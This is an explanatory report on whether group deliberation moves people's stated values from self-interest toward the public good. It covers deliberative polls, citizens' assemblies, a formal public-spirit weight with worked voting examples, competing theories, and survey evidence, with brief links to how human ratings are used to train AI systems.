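# Does deliberation move people's stated values from self-interest toward the public good?

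## What counts as a shift from self-interest to the public good

Governments and AI companies increasingly ask members of the public what a policy, or an AI system, should do. People may answer with everyone affected in mind, or only themselves. A homeowner might oppose a tax for flood defences because she thinks the money would do more good elsewhere, or because her own house stands on a hill, and her "no" looks the same on the form. Since Alexis de Tocqueville and John Stuart Mill in the nineteenth century, many political thinkers have expected people who must give each other reasons to start weighing interests other than their own. This is hard to test because several other changes produce the same answers as a shift toward the public good.

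*Changing hats* (Hughes and Pollard, 2014) describes how the same participant can answer as a citizen, a consumer, a taxpayer, a parent or a patient. The wording of a question can affect which role they answer in. In a recent trial on adult social care in the London borough of Camden, for example, over 1,200 residents answered a question about what would matter most if "you or a loved one" needed care (Demos, *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*). That question is a sensible way to learn what families need, but a poor way to learn what residents think the borough owes to people outside their families.

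AI developers face the same difficulty when they train language models on human ratings. Typically people rank a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model toward the high-ranked ones. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely settle whether the rankings are meant to extend the developer's own judgment, supply evidence about facts or community standards, or carry authority because the raters represent the population. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each prompt "according to their own preference". OpenAI acknowledged that this design left out wider social effects, such as political persuasion at scale, and that better methods would allow more time for deliberation. Raters may also misreport their views to pull the model toward their own goals, the problem that *Strategyproof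 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses. Some may have no settled view to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

### Terms

An *elicited value* is a preference or judgment that a person states or reveals when asked, by survey, vote, payment or discussion. *Self-interest* is the weight a person gives to gains and losses that fall on themselves or their household. ProSocial World's *We like to think people vote against their self interest* points out that researchers often define self-interest more narrowly, as short-term economic benefit to oneself and one's family. The narrower definition is easier to measure, but it leaves out long-term interests, such as that of a healthy forty-year-old who supports care homes because she expects to need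 one.

A *public-regarding judgment* gives weight to everyone affected, even when doing so disadvantages the person judging. The term goes back at least to Wilson and Banfield (1964). *Public-Regardingness as a Value Premise in Voting Behavior* proposed that voters in some ethnic and income groups base their choices on an idea of the community's welfare more than others do. That paper compared groups of voters, while research on deliberation compares the same people before and after they talk. Any shift is a matter of degree, since almost nobody is purely selfish or purely selfless. In *The purpose of deliberative democracy, part 3*, Thompson and Guttmann name "limited generosity" as a source of moral disagreement and see encouraging public-spirited perspectives as one of deliberation's purposes.

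*Deliberation* here means organised group discussion in which people exchange and weigh reasons. *Deliberative Distortions* defines it similarly, as an open-minded weighing of arguments and evidence for and against the alternatives, and Fishkin's *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* adds that the setting must be civil. Economists and some political scientists also use "deliberation" for slow thinking done alone. For example, a study in the *American Journal of Political Science*, summarised in AJPS's *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (2023), compares "public" with "individual deliberation". This report calls thinking alone *solitary reflection*, because experiments on it cannot by themselves show what talking to other people does.

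### How a deliberative poll and a citizens' assembly run

The political scientist James Fishkin first described the deliberative poll in 1988. It goes as follows:

1. Organisers draw a random sample of the population and survey its members on the issue.
2. They invite the sample to meet, in person or online, and send everyone briefing material that sets out the competing arguments. They also publish the material, so that outsiders can check its balance.
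3. Participants talk in small groups, each with a trained moderator, and agree on questions they want answered.
4. Experts and politicians who disagree with one another take those questions.
5. Participants answer the original survey questions again, in private.

The event commonly lasts a weekend, and participants don't have to reach agreement. Researchers survey each person before and after, and the result is the difference between the two surveys. Measuring each person twice is a considerable strength, but the difference combines the effects of reading a briefing, hearing experts, talking to strangers and having a weekend to think. Hughes and Pollard report that researchers disagree about what changes people's opinions. Some credit information and private thought, and others credit the discussion itself.

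A citizens' assembly works toward a joint answer. Organisers usually invite a large number of people at random, then draw members by lot from those who accept, so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and similar respects. Members spend the first sessions learning from experts and people with a stake in the issue. They then discuss the options at small tables with facilitators, draft recommendations and vote on them, often over several weekends. The Camden trial uses much of this format. After the open question, the organisers randomly chose 41 residents to reflect the borough's population, and the group discussed social care over three online sessions. Demos planned to take their ideas back to the wider borough for comment and then return to the 41 for final conclusions.

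An assembly's recommendations show what its members could agree to, but a member may vote for a compromise without changing her mind about anything. Researchers have to survey members separately to find out whether individual members' values changed.

### Three possible signs of a shift

The most direct sign of a shift is that people accept a personal loss to benefit others. *Does Deliberation Increase Public‐Spiritedness?* (Wang, Fishkin and Luskin, 2020) defines the shift as people's greater support for policies that benefit the community, "even at some possible cost to themselves". Its evidence comes from polls on energy in Texas and concerns *willingness to pay*, the amount a person says they would give up for a stated benefit. According to the anonymous notes in adambrown.info's *The dual influence of self-interest and societal interest in public opinion*, the political scientist Funk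 similarly saw citizens sacrificing their own interest for the public's as strong evidence.

An answer that favors the public good is far stronger evidence of people's values if they stick to it once it goes against their own interests. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) ran a test of this kind, without any discussion among participants, in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. People played a tree-harvesting game in groups of four, with some places much richer than others. Each participant chose a rule for an AI assistant, either to help the worst-off players or to collect as many trees as possible. Only some knew their own place when they chose. After the round, the researchers reshuffled the places and asked again. The second of five studies looked at players who had chosen the worst-off rule, had benefited from it, and would now lose its help. Among them, 66% of those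 who had first chosen without knowing their place stuck with the rule, compared with 30% of those who had known.

Even so, accepting a cost counts as a shift toward the public good only if the cost exceeds what the person gets back. If someone would pay 5 for flood defences that save her 6, self-interest alone could explain her choice. Respondents also don't have to pay the sums they state on a questionnaire.

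People may also start to give reasons that appeal to the common good. This is weaker evidence of a shift, partly because people can offer such reasons without giving anything up, and a clever advocate can find one for almost any private interest. It is also somewhat circular, because deliberation can be defined by the use of such reasons. The political scientist Tali Mendelberg, quoted in *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023), describes it as dialogue whose participants argue from "the needs or principles of everyone affected". If moderators encourage that kind of reason, hearing more of it shows that participants followed the format. Agreement with general statements is also weak evidence, because people can agree without giving anything up. Hughes and Pollard cite a British deliberative poll after which more participants agreed that voters should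 put the public before themselves and their families.

Stated reasons still have some value as evidence. In the first tree-harvesting study, whether participants mentioned fairness unprompted explained about half of the variation in which rule they chose behind the veil of ignorance, while their attitudes to risk explained 6.5%. But those participants were explaining their choice to researchers, without a discussion group listening.

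The third possible sign is support for policies that help others, but the supporter may be one of the people helped. *No Man is an Island* (2011) makes this point about voters who reward governments for a good national economy. Some researchers had interpreted such voting as altruism, but a voter may support the public interest because she benefits from it as a member of the public. The same doubt applies to a deliberative poll in New Haven, mentioned by Hughes and Pollard, in which support rose for sharing revenue between towns. To judge whether the rise reflected generosity, one would need to know how much of it came from residents of towns that stood to pay.

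### The public-spirit weight

Flanigan and colleagues give a way of writing down what a shift would be. Suppose *n* people vote on some options. Person *i* gets a benefit *u*ᵢ(*a*) from option *a*, and sw(*a*), the social welfare of *a*, is the sum of everyone's benefits from it. The person then ranks the options by

*v*ᵢ(*a*) = (1 − γᵢ) · *u*ᵢ(*a*) + γᵢ · sw(*a*)/*n*

The person's *public-spirit weight*, γᵢ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. At 0, the person considers only their own benefit, which is the usual assumption in voting theory. At 1, they consider only the average benefit to everyone, including themselves. In these terms, a shift from self-interest to the public good is a rise in γᵢ while the benefits stay the same.

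The paper's main results concern how a higher γ affects elections. In an election with 100 voters and two options, fifty voters might get 1 from option A and nothing from B, while the other fifty get nothing from A and 100 from B. Selfish voters would split evenly, so a tie-break may elect A, although B would produce 100 times as much total benefit. Rankings don't show how strongly people are affected, so with selfish voters, any rule that picks a winner from rankings alone, without using chance, can elect an option with an arbitrarily small fraction of the best option's total benefit.

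A little public spirit changes this. In the example, A's supporters switch to B once their γ passes about 0.02. Someone who cares about the average but still ranks the worse option first must benefit a lot from it personally, and that benefit counts toward the total. So an option that many such people prefer cannot be very bad. For a majority vote between two options, Flanigan and colleagues' bound implies that the better option's total benefit is at most 2(1 − γ)/γ + 1 times the winner's, where γ is the lowest weight among the voters. This limit is 19 times at γ = 0.1, 3 times at 0.5 and about 1.2 times at 0.9.

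With more than two options, the limit depends on the voting rule. Under Copeland's rule, which elects the option that wins the most head-to-head contests, the limit is the square of the two-option limit, regardless of the number of options. Under plurality, which elects the option ranked first by the most voters, the limit rises with the number of options. Under the veto rule, which elects the option ranked last by the fewest voters, there is no limit, however high γ is.

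If every voter has the same γ and it rises equally for all of them, the worst possible loss never gets larger under any voting rule, but the outcome of a particular election can still get worse. Suppose two voters get 10 from option A, 1 from B and 1.5 from C, while three voters get 4, 5 and 0. Each first place earns two points and each second place earns one. If the voters are selfish, A wins by 7 points to 6. If everyone's γ rises to 0.2, the only change in the rankings is that the first two voters move B above C. B then wins by 8 points to 7, and the average benefit falls from 6.4 to 3.4. Flanigan and colleagues prove that no reasonable rule avoids all such cases when there are three or more options.

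The problem is harder when a budget covers several projects. *The Distortion of Public-Spirited Participatory Budgeting*, by Bedaywi, Flanigan and colleagues, shows that when voters rank single projects, the worst-case loss grows with the number of projects even if everyone is fully public-spirited, because a ranking does not show whether one expensive project is worth several cheap ones. Voters have to rank whole bundles of projects to keep the loss under a fixed limit.

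These are all theorems about what follows if γ rises. Flanigan and colleagues rely on experiments by others, including Wang and colleagues, for the claim that deliberation raises γ, and they call for more experiments.

### Ten residents

In a smaller example, a scheme would cost six of ten residents 1 each and give the other four 4 each. The total gain is 16 − 6 = 10, so the average gain is 1. Selfish residents reject the scheme by six votes to four. A loser with public-spirit weight γ values it at (1 − γ)(−1) + γ(1) = −1 + 2γ, so a loser's vote for it suggests that γ exceeds one half. A winner values it at 4(1 − γ) + γ = 4 − 3γ, which is above zero at any weight, so a winner's vote for it doesn't reveal γ.

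| γ, the same for everyone | Value to a loser | Value to a winner | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 | 4 | 6 to 4 against |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 3.25 | 6 to 4 against |
| 0.45 | −0.1 | 2.65 | 6 to 4 against |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 2.35 | 10 to 0 in favour |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 to 0 in favour |

(The theorems assume that no benefit is negative. Adding 1 to every payoff, including what residents get if nothing changes, meets that condition and leaves the choices as they are.)

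Only the losers' votes contain information about γ, because the winners vote yes regardless. A study that reports total support for a generous policy, without separating those who pay from those who gain, therefore loses most of the information it needs. A yes-or-no vote can also miss large changes in γ. A rise from 0 to 0.45 doesn't change the result, while a rise from 0.45 to 0.55 makes it unanimous. Asking people how much they would pay detects changes that the vote misses.

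### Changes that can pass for a rise in γ

New facts about costs and benefits can change a vote without changing the voter's values. A loser with γ = 0.25 values the scheme at −0.5 and opposes it. If he learns from the briefing that lower insurance bills turn his loss of 1 into a gain of 0.5, he will vote yes, as would a perfectly selfish man in his place. Or he may learn that the four winners would gain 10 each instead of 4. The average gain is then 3.4, so he values the scheme at 0.1 and votes yes. This second vote depends on his regard for the public, but that regard is the same as when he arrived. In *Deliberative Distortions*, part of the purpose of deliberation is to help participants learn which policies fit the values and interests they already have.

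Learning facts changes people's opinions in deliberative polls. Hughes and Pollard report that gains in knowledge drove the changes in opinion at an Australian poll on whether the country should become a republic. To distinguish learning from a change in values, researchers need to ask participants how they think a proposal would help or harm them and others, then check whether people whose beliefs about this stayed the same still changed their opinions.

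Participants may also express support for the public good to win the group's approval. A loser with γ = 0.3 values the scheme at −0.4. If the group's approval is worth 0.5 to her, she will support the scheme aloud but still oppose it in private. Private questionnaires at the end of a deliberative poll remove most of the audience, though participants who have spent a weekend as the organisers' guests may still guess what the organisers hope to find. An anonymous choice with real money at stake is a stricter test of whether values have changed.

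Loyalty limited to the discussion group is the hardest of these changes to detect, because the person really does give something up for other people. In experiments on social dilemmas, where each person gains by holding back but all do better if everyone contributes, talking face to face raises cooperation more than any other intervention. Mendelberg, whom Hughes and Pollard quote at length, attributes this partly to people coming to see the group as part of who they are, and concludes that it is still uncertain whether such talk makes anyone care more about others in general.

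In the ten-resident example, suppose two losers discuss the scheme with the four winners and come to give weight to the average gain within their group of six. That average is (16 − 2)/6, or about 2.3, and the two losers will support the scheme once the weight they give it passes 0.3. If six losers meet together instead, their group's average is −1, and they will vote no however loyal they become to one another. Residents who cared about all ten would vote the same way in either group, provided they had the same facts. Researchers can therefore test for group loyalty by varying who sits with whom, or by asking participants to give something up for people who aren't represented in the group.

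## Four views of what discussion does to self-interest

Political theorists disagree about what discussion mainly does to self-interest. Some expect that having to justify themselves to others changes what people want. Others think people keep the same wants and learn to present them better. Critics of deliberation say a group can push its members' views in directions that have little to do with the public good. Some survey researchers doubt that people's answers were very selfish before discussion.

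### Discussion changes what people want

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill argued that people learn to think about the public by doing public work, such as serving on a jury or in a parish office. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on empathy and common interest* quotes his view that this work requires the citizen to "weigh interests not his own" and apply principles that exist for the general good. Mill thought someone who never did anything jointly with his neighbours would see them only as rivals.

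Tocqueville, who travelled in the United States in the 1830s, described a more gradual change. A landowner who cares nothing for his town's affairs will still take an interest if the town wants to run a road past his estate. He then finds that he and his neighbours need each other's help. In Tocqueville's account, people attend to public business at first because they have to, then because they choose to, and eventually acquire a taste for it.

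The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the exchange of reasons a much larger role. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, reconstructs his theory as a rule and a psychological claim. The rule is that nobody can argue in a public debate that the group should choose something just because it benefits the speaker. The claim is that people who keep appealing to the common good will eventually come to care about it. Elster, who is largely sympathetic to the theory, notes that the rule alone would produce only lip service to the common good.

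The American philosopher Joshua Cohen made a similar argument in 1989. Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, quote his view that the common good consists of the interests and ideals "that survive deliberation". For the homeowner on the hill who opposes the flood tax, the steps would go roughly like this:

1. She wants to avoid the tax and has to defend her position to neighbours who live by the river.
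2. Her own saving gives them no reason to agree with her, so she looks for a reason that they could accept. She argues that people should pay for protection in proportion to their risk.
3. The neighbours reply that everyone's taxes pay for gritting the steep road to her house, and that her children's school stands on low ground.
4. She can't find a reason for opposing the tax that she would still accept if she lived by the river.
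5. Her wish to avoid the tax weakens, and she gives her neighbours' losses more weight the next time a similar question comes up.

Her public-spirit weight, γ, rises only in the last step. If she hadn't thought about the school, that reply alone could change her vote for entirely selfish reasons.

Cohen explains the last step by arguing that an aim loses its force once a person finds she can't justify it to others. He says this requires her to be committed to settling the question by argument, and to expect that the others will be reasonable and that the group's conclusion will govern what happens afterwards. Many deliberative polls are only advisory, so they may not meet the last condition.

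An easier explanation is that people dislike saying one thing and thinking another, so they adjust what they think. Elster warns that this argument is dangerous for defenders of deliberation. A preference someone adopts to relieve discomfort is no more her own than one she copies from a crowd. Habermas's theory requires that the reasons themselves change her mind.

Robert Goodin's essay "Laundering Preferences" makes the weaker claim that people hold several sets of preferences at once, some about their own lives and some about everyone's, and that collective decisions bring out those about everyone. Part of his argument is that one vote almost never decides an election, so a voter gains next to nothing by voting for her own financial interest but can still have the satisfaction of taking the right side. He also cites anthropologists who watched village meetings in Thailand. Villagers often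 voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, and the community's needs counted for more as the discussion went on.

Goodin's other example concerns time. At mid-twentieth-century death rates, a forty-year-old American had reason to discount future benefits by about 0.4% a year, and an Indian of the same age by 2.15%, just because they might not live to enjoy them. Yet people vote for projects that will hardly begin to pay off before they die. If Goodin is right, nobody's preferences need to change. The same person would have a higher γ at a town meeting than in a shop, and a researcher who surveyed her as a citizen before and after the meeting might find no difference.

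Fishkin's original aim for the deliberative poll, in a 1995 passage that Gastil and colleagues quote, was to find out what people would think about an issue if they had a proper chance to study it. That aim did not require people to become less selfish. Better-informed answers could even be more selfish, for example if tenants learn that a popular scheme will raise their rents. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* gives another purpose for exchanging reasons, which is to show respect for the people who will have to live under the decision. That purpose would remain even if discussion didn't change what anyone wanted.

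### Discussion changes what people say

In his 1990s work on how assemblies write constitutions, Elster described a "civilizing force of hypocrisy" that leads speakers in front of an audience to replace selfish claims with impartial ones, whether or not they mean what they say. He argued that this can improve decisions even if every speaker is insincere, because an impartial argument limits the person who uses it.

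One limit is consistency, because a speaker who has appealed to a principle can't easily drop it when it starts to cost her money. Another is that a principle that fits her interests perfectly will fool nobody, so she has to pick one that fits less well. Suppose the flood tax is 100 per household and the homeowner wants to pay nothing. She can't propose an exemption for her own street. If she proposes that people pay according to their risk, she has to accept a charge of, say, 30 for the low-lying roads and school her family uses. The next year the council applies her principle to gritting hill roads and bills her another 50. She ends up paying 80 of the 100 she wanted to avoid, although her γ may still be zero.

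How much this limits people depends on how many respectable principles they can choose from. In a 1986 essay, Elster points out that there are usually many ways to serve the common good, each with an extra benefit for some group. Members of that group then tend to adopt an economic theory on which only their favourite arrangement would serve the common good. His example is the economic theory behind the early Reagan administration. Wishful thinking would be enough to explain why its supporters believed it, so he doesn't accuse them of lying. In a later book he estimated that wage negotiators could find well over a hundred plausible-sounding norms to justify a claim. Tocqueville had noticed the same habit in American politicians, who worked out their own interest first and looked for a principle afterwards.

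Hypocrisy may also turn into sincerity. Elster takes this idea from Pascal, who advised people who wanted to believe in God to act as if they already did, expecting belief to follow. Someone who praises the common good for long enough, even half-heartedly, may come to mean it. Elster assumes this takes time, so a weekend-long deliberative poll may be too short to show it.

The economist Timur Kuran is more pessimistic about pretence. He uses the term *preference falsification* for expressing a preference other than one's private one because of perceived social pressure. In his theory, people weigh the discomfort of misrepresenting themselves against the damage that honesty would do to their reputation. That damage shrinks as more people speak up, so each person has a threshold for how many others must do so before she will say what she thinks.

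Small differences in these thresholds can have large effects. Suppose four people at a table privately oppose a generous scheme. The first will object regardless, the second will object once one person has, the third once two have, and the fourth once three have. All four end up objecting. If the first person instead waits for someone else to object, nobody does, and everyone at the table appears to agree, although their private opinions are the same as before.

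Kuran also thinks that pretence can become sincere, but through a worse process than the one Elster describes. To be convincing, people who hide their preferences must repeat the arguments for the view they pretend to hold. Everyone then hears fewer objections. Eventually people support the official view sincerely, because nobody around them has mentioned its faults for years.

A secret ballot lets people drop any pretence of public spirit. In *Unveiling the Vote*, Brennan and Pettit argue for open voting instead, because people who have to answer for their choices will vote in ways they can defend to others. They accept that bribery and intimidation are dangers, but think many modern societies could prevent them without secrecy. Mill also favoured open voting. But if the good effects of deliberation depend on voting in public, they come at least partly from having an audience, and would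 probably fade when participants fill in a questionnaire alone.

### Discussion distorts people's views

Privacy protects people who are hiding their real preferences, but not people whose preferences have really changed for a bad reason. Elster worries about *conformity*, moving toward the majority's position because it is the majority's. He would trust a decision more if a minority had voted against it than if it were unanimous, since a majority might consist largely of people who were following one another. He also points out that the errors of isolated, selfish voters may partly cancel out, while members of a group that reinforces its own bias all make the same error.

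The legal scholar Cass Sunstein based his criticism on *group polarization*, in which discussion moves a group's average view further toward the extreme it already leaned to. One cause is a skewed pool of arguments. Suppose three people each know two arguments for a scheme and one against it, all of them different, and each person's support equals the number of arguments for minus the number against. They all start at +1. After they share their arguments, each knows six for and three against, and stands at +3. They moved because they responded sensibly to new arguments, without giving in to pressure. Their views would not have changed if they had all known the same arguments at the start.

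The other cause is *social comparison*, in which people learn what others choose and move toward what looks admirable, even without hearing any arguments. A woman who thinks her offer of 20 to flood victims is generous may raise it when she learns that the rest of the table would give 30. In a group that admires toughness with public money, she might lower it instead. So both of Sunstein's mechanisms could make people more public-spirited or more selfish, depending on where the group started. Organisers of deliberative polls use random samples and balanced briefings partly to keep one side from winning by numbers alone.

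The political scientist Lynn Sanders, in "Against Deliberation" (1997), objected that equal rules don't make people equal in a discussion. Drawing on research about American juries, she argued that people of higher status talk more and persuade more, and that listeners discount what some people say however well they say it. This leads to *domination*, in which a group's average view moves toward that of its socially advantaged members. She also distrusted the demand for calm talk about shared problems. A woman who complains that the rest of the town treats her street badly can easily sound self-interested. Sanders wanted people to be able to tell their own stories without first looking for common ground. If she is right, when fewer people in a discussion mention their own interests, the reason may be that the weaker members have stopped pressing their claims.

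Richard Posner, then a federal judge, was suspicious of the people who organise deliberation. Reviewing a proposal for a Deliberation Day, on which Americans would meet to discuss a coming election, he sensed "a power grab by the articulate class", the people who are best at deliberating (quoted in Gastil and colleagues). He thought that many supporters of deliberation wanted particular policies, and complained that they were reluctant to say which policies they disliked but would accept. On the left, the economist Dean Baker noted in 2010 that a prominent conservative had helped fund a series of public forums on the American budget, and dismissed the forums as a "propaganda exercise".

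Part of Posner's charge is testable. If the format favours certain policies, opinion should move in the same direction at event after event. Gastil and colleagues examined 65 survey statements on which participants in deliberative polls in the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark had significantly changed their views. The changes tended to favour international cooperation, equality and collective over individual responsibility. The researchers suggest that after a weekend of talking about the common good, people may have it more in mind when they fill in the final questionnaire. But they only had data on statements where opinion had moved, so they couldn't tell how often discussion has this effect. The pattern was clearest in statements of fact rather than of value, which could be either because the briefings were one-sided or because participants learned things that were true.

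### People were not very selfish to begin with

If people already answer survey questions with the public good in mind, discussion has little selfishness to remove. Goodin's point about voting applies even more strongly to surveys, because a selfish answer gains the respondent nothing. The psychologist David Sears and his colleagues found that broad political values predicted Americans' presidential votes much better than self-interest did. On this view, people who change their minds in a discussion do so mostly because they have learned something.

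The formula for γ shows why these two ideas are compatible. Take a resident with γ = 0.8 who would lose 1 from a flood scheme and believes that residents would lose 0.5 each on average. She values the scheme at 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.6 and votes against it. If she then learns that the average resident would gain 1, her valuation rises to 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6 and she votes for it. If she instead became perfectly public-spirited (γ = 1) but kept her original belief, her valuation would rise only to −0.5 and she would still vote against it.

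A resident with γ = 0.1 who learns the same fact moves only from −0.95 to −0.8 and votes no. Learning what happens to other people has the largest effect on those who already care about them. So if a briefing about other people's losses changes many votes, that is some evidence that the voters were already public-spirited.

If this view is right and information causes most of the change in people's answers, then a good briefing read at home should change them about as much as a weekend of discussion, for much less money. But information is hard to separate completely from discussion. A tenant who describes what happened to her family after the last flood tells her neighbours something they didn't know, and may also make them care more about her.

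### Self-interest as part of good deliberation

In a 2010 article, Jane Mansbridge and eight other theorists argued that deliberation should under certain conditions include "both self-interest and the negotiation of conflicting interests", in a passage that Involve quotes. They rejected the assumption, made in much of this debate, that good discussion should leave people less self-interested. Mansbridge had already argued in *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation* that theorists should stop treating negotiation as the opposite of deliberation, because interests conflict whenever a common decision affects who gets what. The 2010 article accepts bargaining only when participants treat one another as equals, propose terms that they can justify as fair, and make no threats.

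One reason for letting people state their interests is that a group can't find a fair arrangement without knowing what each person stands to lose. Another is that, as Mansbridge and Christopher Karpowitz warned in 2005, too much emphasis on common interests "obfuscates real conflict".

In the scheme that costs six residents 1 each and gives four residents 4 each, the six may let it pass and bear the loss if they feel that they may only talk about the town as a whole. If they say openly that it would cost them money, the group can look for a remedy. The four winners could pay 3 each into a fund, which would give each of the six 2. Everyone then gains 1, which is also the average gain. A perfectly selfish resident and a perfectly public-spirited one therefore value the settlement equally, and γ cannot be inferred from their votes for it.

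Researchers could still look for fairness in how people bargain. The six are a majority, so they could refuse to vote for the scheme until they got nearly everything. Selfish winners would agree to pay almost 4 each, which would give each of the six almost 2.7. By settling for 2, the six give up about 0.7 each. Mansbridge and her co-authors consider this kind of restraint a better sign of good deliberation than people no longer mentioning what they want for themselves.

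### A proposed citizens' assembly on frontier AI

Some current proposals rely heavily on deliberation. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang argue for a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for slower frontier AI development that September, and Elon Musk had agreed. Landemore and Tang think this won't be enough, because the American and Chinese governments each fear that the other would use a pause to get ahead.

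Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position, but each of them can leave at any time to catch a hare alone. They all prefer a share of the stag, and a hunter goes after a hare only if he stops trusting the others. If a share of the stag is worth four hares, even a selfish hunter should stay as long as he sees more than a one in four chance that all the others will. The governments and companies therefore need *assurance* rather than less selfish motives. Landemore and Tang take assurance to mean verification of what the companies are doing and a witness that every side finds credible.

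The argument holds only if the comparison is right. A government that believes it would gain more from winning the race than from a safe, shared slowdown has a reason to break the agreement even if it trusts its rival, so assurance won't solve the problem. The assembly's members would also face a harder task than the jurors and parish officers Mill had in mind, since they would have to judge on behalf of people in every country. American and Chinese members might come to trust one another over several weekends without either government trusting the result. Involve raises the related concern that participants in any such body whose values change while they deliberate are arguably no longer representative of the wider public.

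### Where the views disagree

The four views lead to different expectations on five points.

| Point in dispute | Discussion changes what people want | Discussion changes what people say | Discussion distorts views | People mainly learn facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How selfish are answers at the start? | Fairly selfish | Fairly selfish, at least in private | It varies between groups | Not very selfish |
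| Do people accept real costs for others? | More than they did before | Rarely, once they actually have to pay | Only if the group already leaned that way | Those who were already willing do, once they know the facts |
| Does the change last in private? | Yes | No, unless pretence has become habit | It can | Yes, while people remember the facts |
| Who counts as the public? | Everyone affected | Whoever is listening | The group, or its dominant members | Whoever people already cared about |
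| Does group pressure explain the change? | No | It explains what people say aloud | Often, along with one-sided arguments | No |

The starting point limits how much discussion can raise γ. If people start with an average γ of 0.8, even perfect deliberation can raise it by only 0.2.

Evidence about costs is often ambiguous. Involve describes a budget discussion in a politically conservative American state where residents recommended higher taxes to preserve public programmes. But the residents were recommending the taxes, not paying them, and some may have used the programmes themselves.

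If people keep their new views in private, that counts against Kuran's explanation. It doesn't rule out conformity or polarization, because people who change their views for those reasons really hold the new ones.

The question of who counts as the public is hardest for people who can't attend. Elster observes that a vote among the living might stop them from dumping garbage in one another's backyards, but not from leaving it for later generations. Under Habermas's theory, later generations would be better protected, because participants have to defend their choices with reasons that hold for everyone. Hypocrisy protects them much less, since it depends on an audience that might object, and future people can't.

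Researchers can test whether polarization explains a change by comparing groups that began with different leanings. Even groups that initially leaned toward self-interest should become less selfish if discussion makes people more public-spirited, but more selfish if Sunstein's mechanisms are responsible.

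## How self-interested are people's answers before any discussion?

Researchers have used two methods to estimate how self-interested people's answers are before discussion. Some use surveys to check how well people's personal stake in a policy predicts whether they support it. Others run experiments in which some participants don't know how a decision will affect them, and compare their choices with those of participants who do. Self-interest has a weak effect in most of the survey research but a considerable one in experiments on rules for AI.

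### Personal stakes and policy opinions

In 1980 Sears and three colleagues used a 1976 American election survey to compare signs of self-interest, such as being out of work, with *symbolic attitudes*, their term for long-standing commitments such as party loyalty, ideology and racial prejudice. Symbolic attitudes predicted people's views on unemployment, health insurance, school busing and crime much better than self-interest did. *Self-Interest, Symbolic Attitudes, and Support for Public Policy* (2009) extended the comparison to views on guaranteed jobs and national health insurance in surveys from 1972 to 2004, and found the same pattern.

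Sears and the political scientist Carolyn Funk reviewed this kind of research around 1990 and found that self-interest mattered more when the stakes were large, clear and certain, as with some taxes. In California, homeowners were more likely than tenants to support Proposition 13, which cut property taxes in 1978. Homeowners could work out the saving from their tax bills, whereas workers who already have health insurance can't easily tell whether a national scheme would leave them better off.

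This suggests that how self-interested people's answers are before discussion depends on the topic. Residents asked about a local property tax probably give more self-interested answers than people asked whether an AI model should present both sides of a political dispute, because few people in the second group could say which answer would benefit them.

Weak self-interest doesn't imply concern for everyone, though. Someone who opposes busing out of racial prejudice may have nothing to gain personally, but his opinion is hardly based on concern for the public good.

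### A wider measure of interest

Jason Weeden, a lawyer and psychology researcher, and the psychologist Robert Kurzban think their colleagues have badly underestimated self-interest. In their essay for ProSocial World, they compare unemployed Americans with full-time workers. About three quarters of the unemployed, but less than half of full-time workers, thought the government should be responsible for giving unemployed people a decent standard of living. Over half of the unemployed wanted more spending on unemployment benefits, compared with around a quarter of full-time workers.

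Gaps this large are compatible with what Sears found. Suppose 5% of respondents are unemployed, and 55% of them want higher spending, compared with 25% of everyone else. Overall support is 26.5%, 1.5 points more than if the unemployed agreed with everyone else, and employment status explains only about 2% of the variation in answers. So self-interest can strongly affect the answers of people with something at stake and still explain little about public opinion as a whole. A study of deliberation that measures only average opinion could easily miss this effect.

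Weeden and Kurzban also object to the usual definition of self-interest. Researchers call it self-interest when an unemployed woman supports unemployment benefits, even though the benefits also help strangers. But if she belongs to a religious minority and opposes discrimination against it, researchers call this "group interest". Weeden and Kurzban consider the distinction arbitrary and count both as *inclusive interests*, which also cover future needs and non-financial aims, such as a young person's wish to delay having children. They argue that interests defined this way are a major influence on many political opinions, with some exceptions.

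In a review of their book for Econlib (2015), the economist Bryan Caplan replied that self-interest explains a behaviour only if the benefit is large enough. If volunteers work in a soup kitchen every week and get one free lunch at McDonald's a year, they probably don't volunteer for the lunch. It can also be hard to know what someone's interests are. Whether a higher income tax would make a person worse off depends partly on how workers and employers respond to it, which is difficult to measure.

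Researchers also disagree about statistical method. Studies that find self-interest has weak effects typically adjust for other differences between people, such as ideology. In *Rejoinder to Weeden*, Caplan says it would count against his view if Weeden and Kurzban adjusted for ideology and found that it had only a small effect, while their estimates for self-interest shrank by less than a quarter. But this test is too strict if people's interests shape their ideology. Suppose a man loses his job, becomes more left-wing as a result, and therefore supports higher benefits. Comparing him only with equally left-wing workers would hide the effect of losing his job. Without the adjustment, though, researchers would overestimate the effect of self-interest if left-wing people were more likely to have insecure jobs to begin with. Surveying the same people before and after they lose their jobs would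 be a better test than either method.

### What people assume about one another

People tend to overestimate how self-interested others are. In experiments published in 1998, the psychologists Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner found that participants overestimated how much a payment would increase their peers' willingness to give blood. Participants also overestimated how closely people's opinions followed their group's interests, for example how much smokers and non-smokers would disagree about smoking restrictions.

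Miller (2001), in *The norm of self-interest*, argues that Western cultures have a norm that self-interest is and ought to be a powerful motive, so people speak and act as if they cared more about material gain than they do. Weeden and Kurzban think people are biased in the other direction, and like to believe that their political views come from principle and concern for others.

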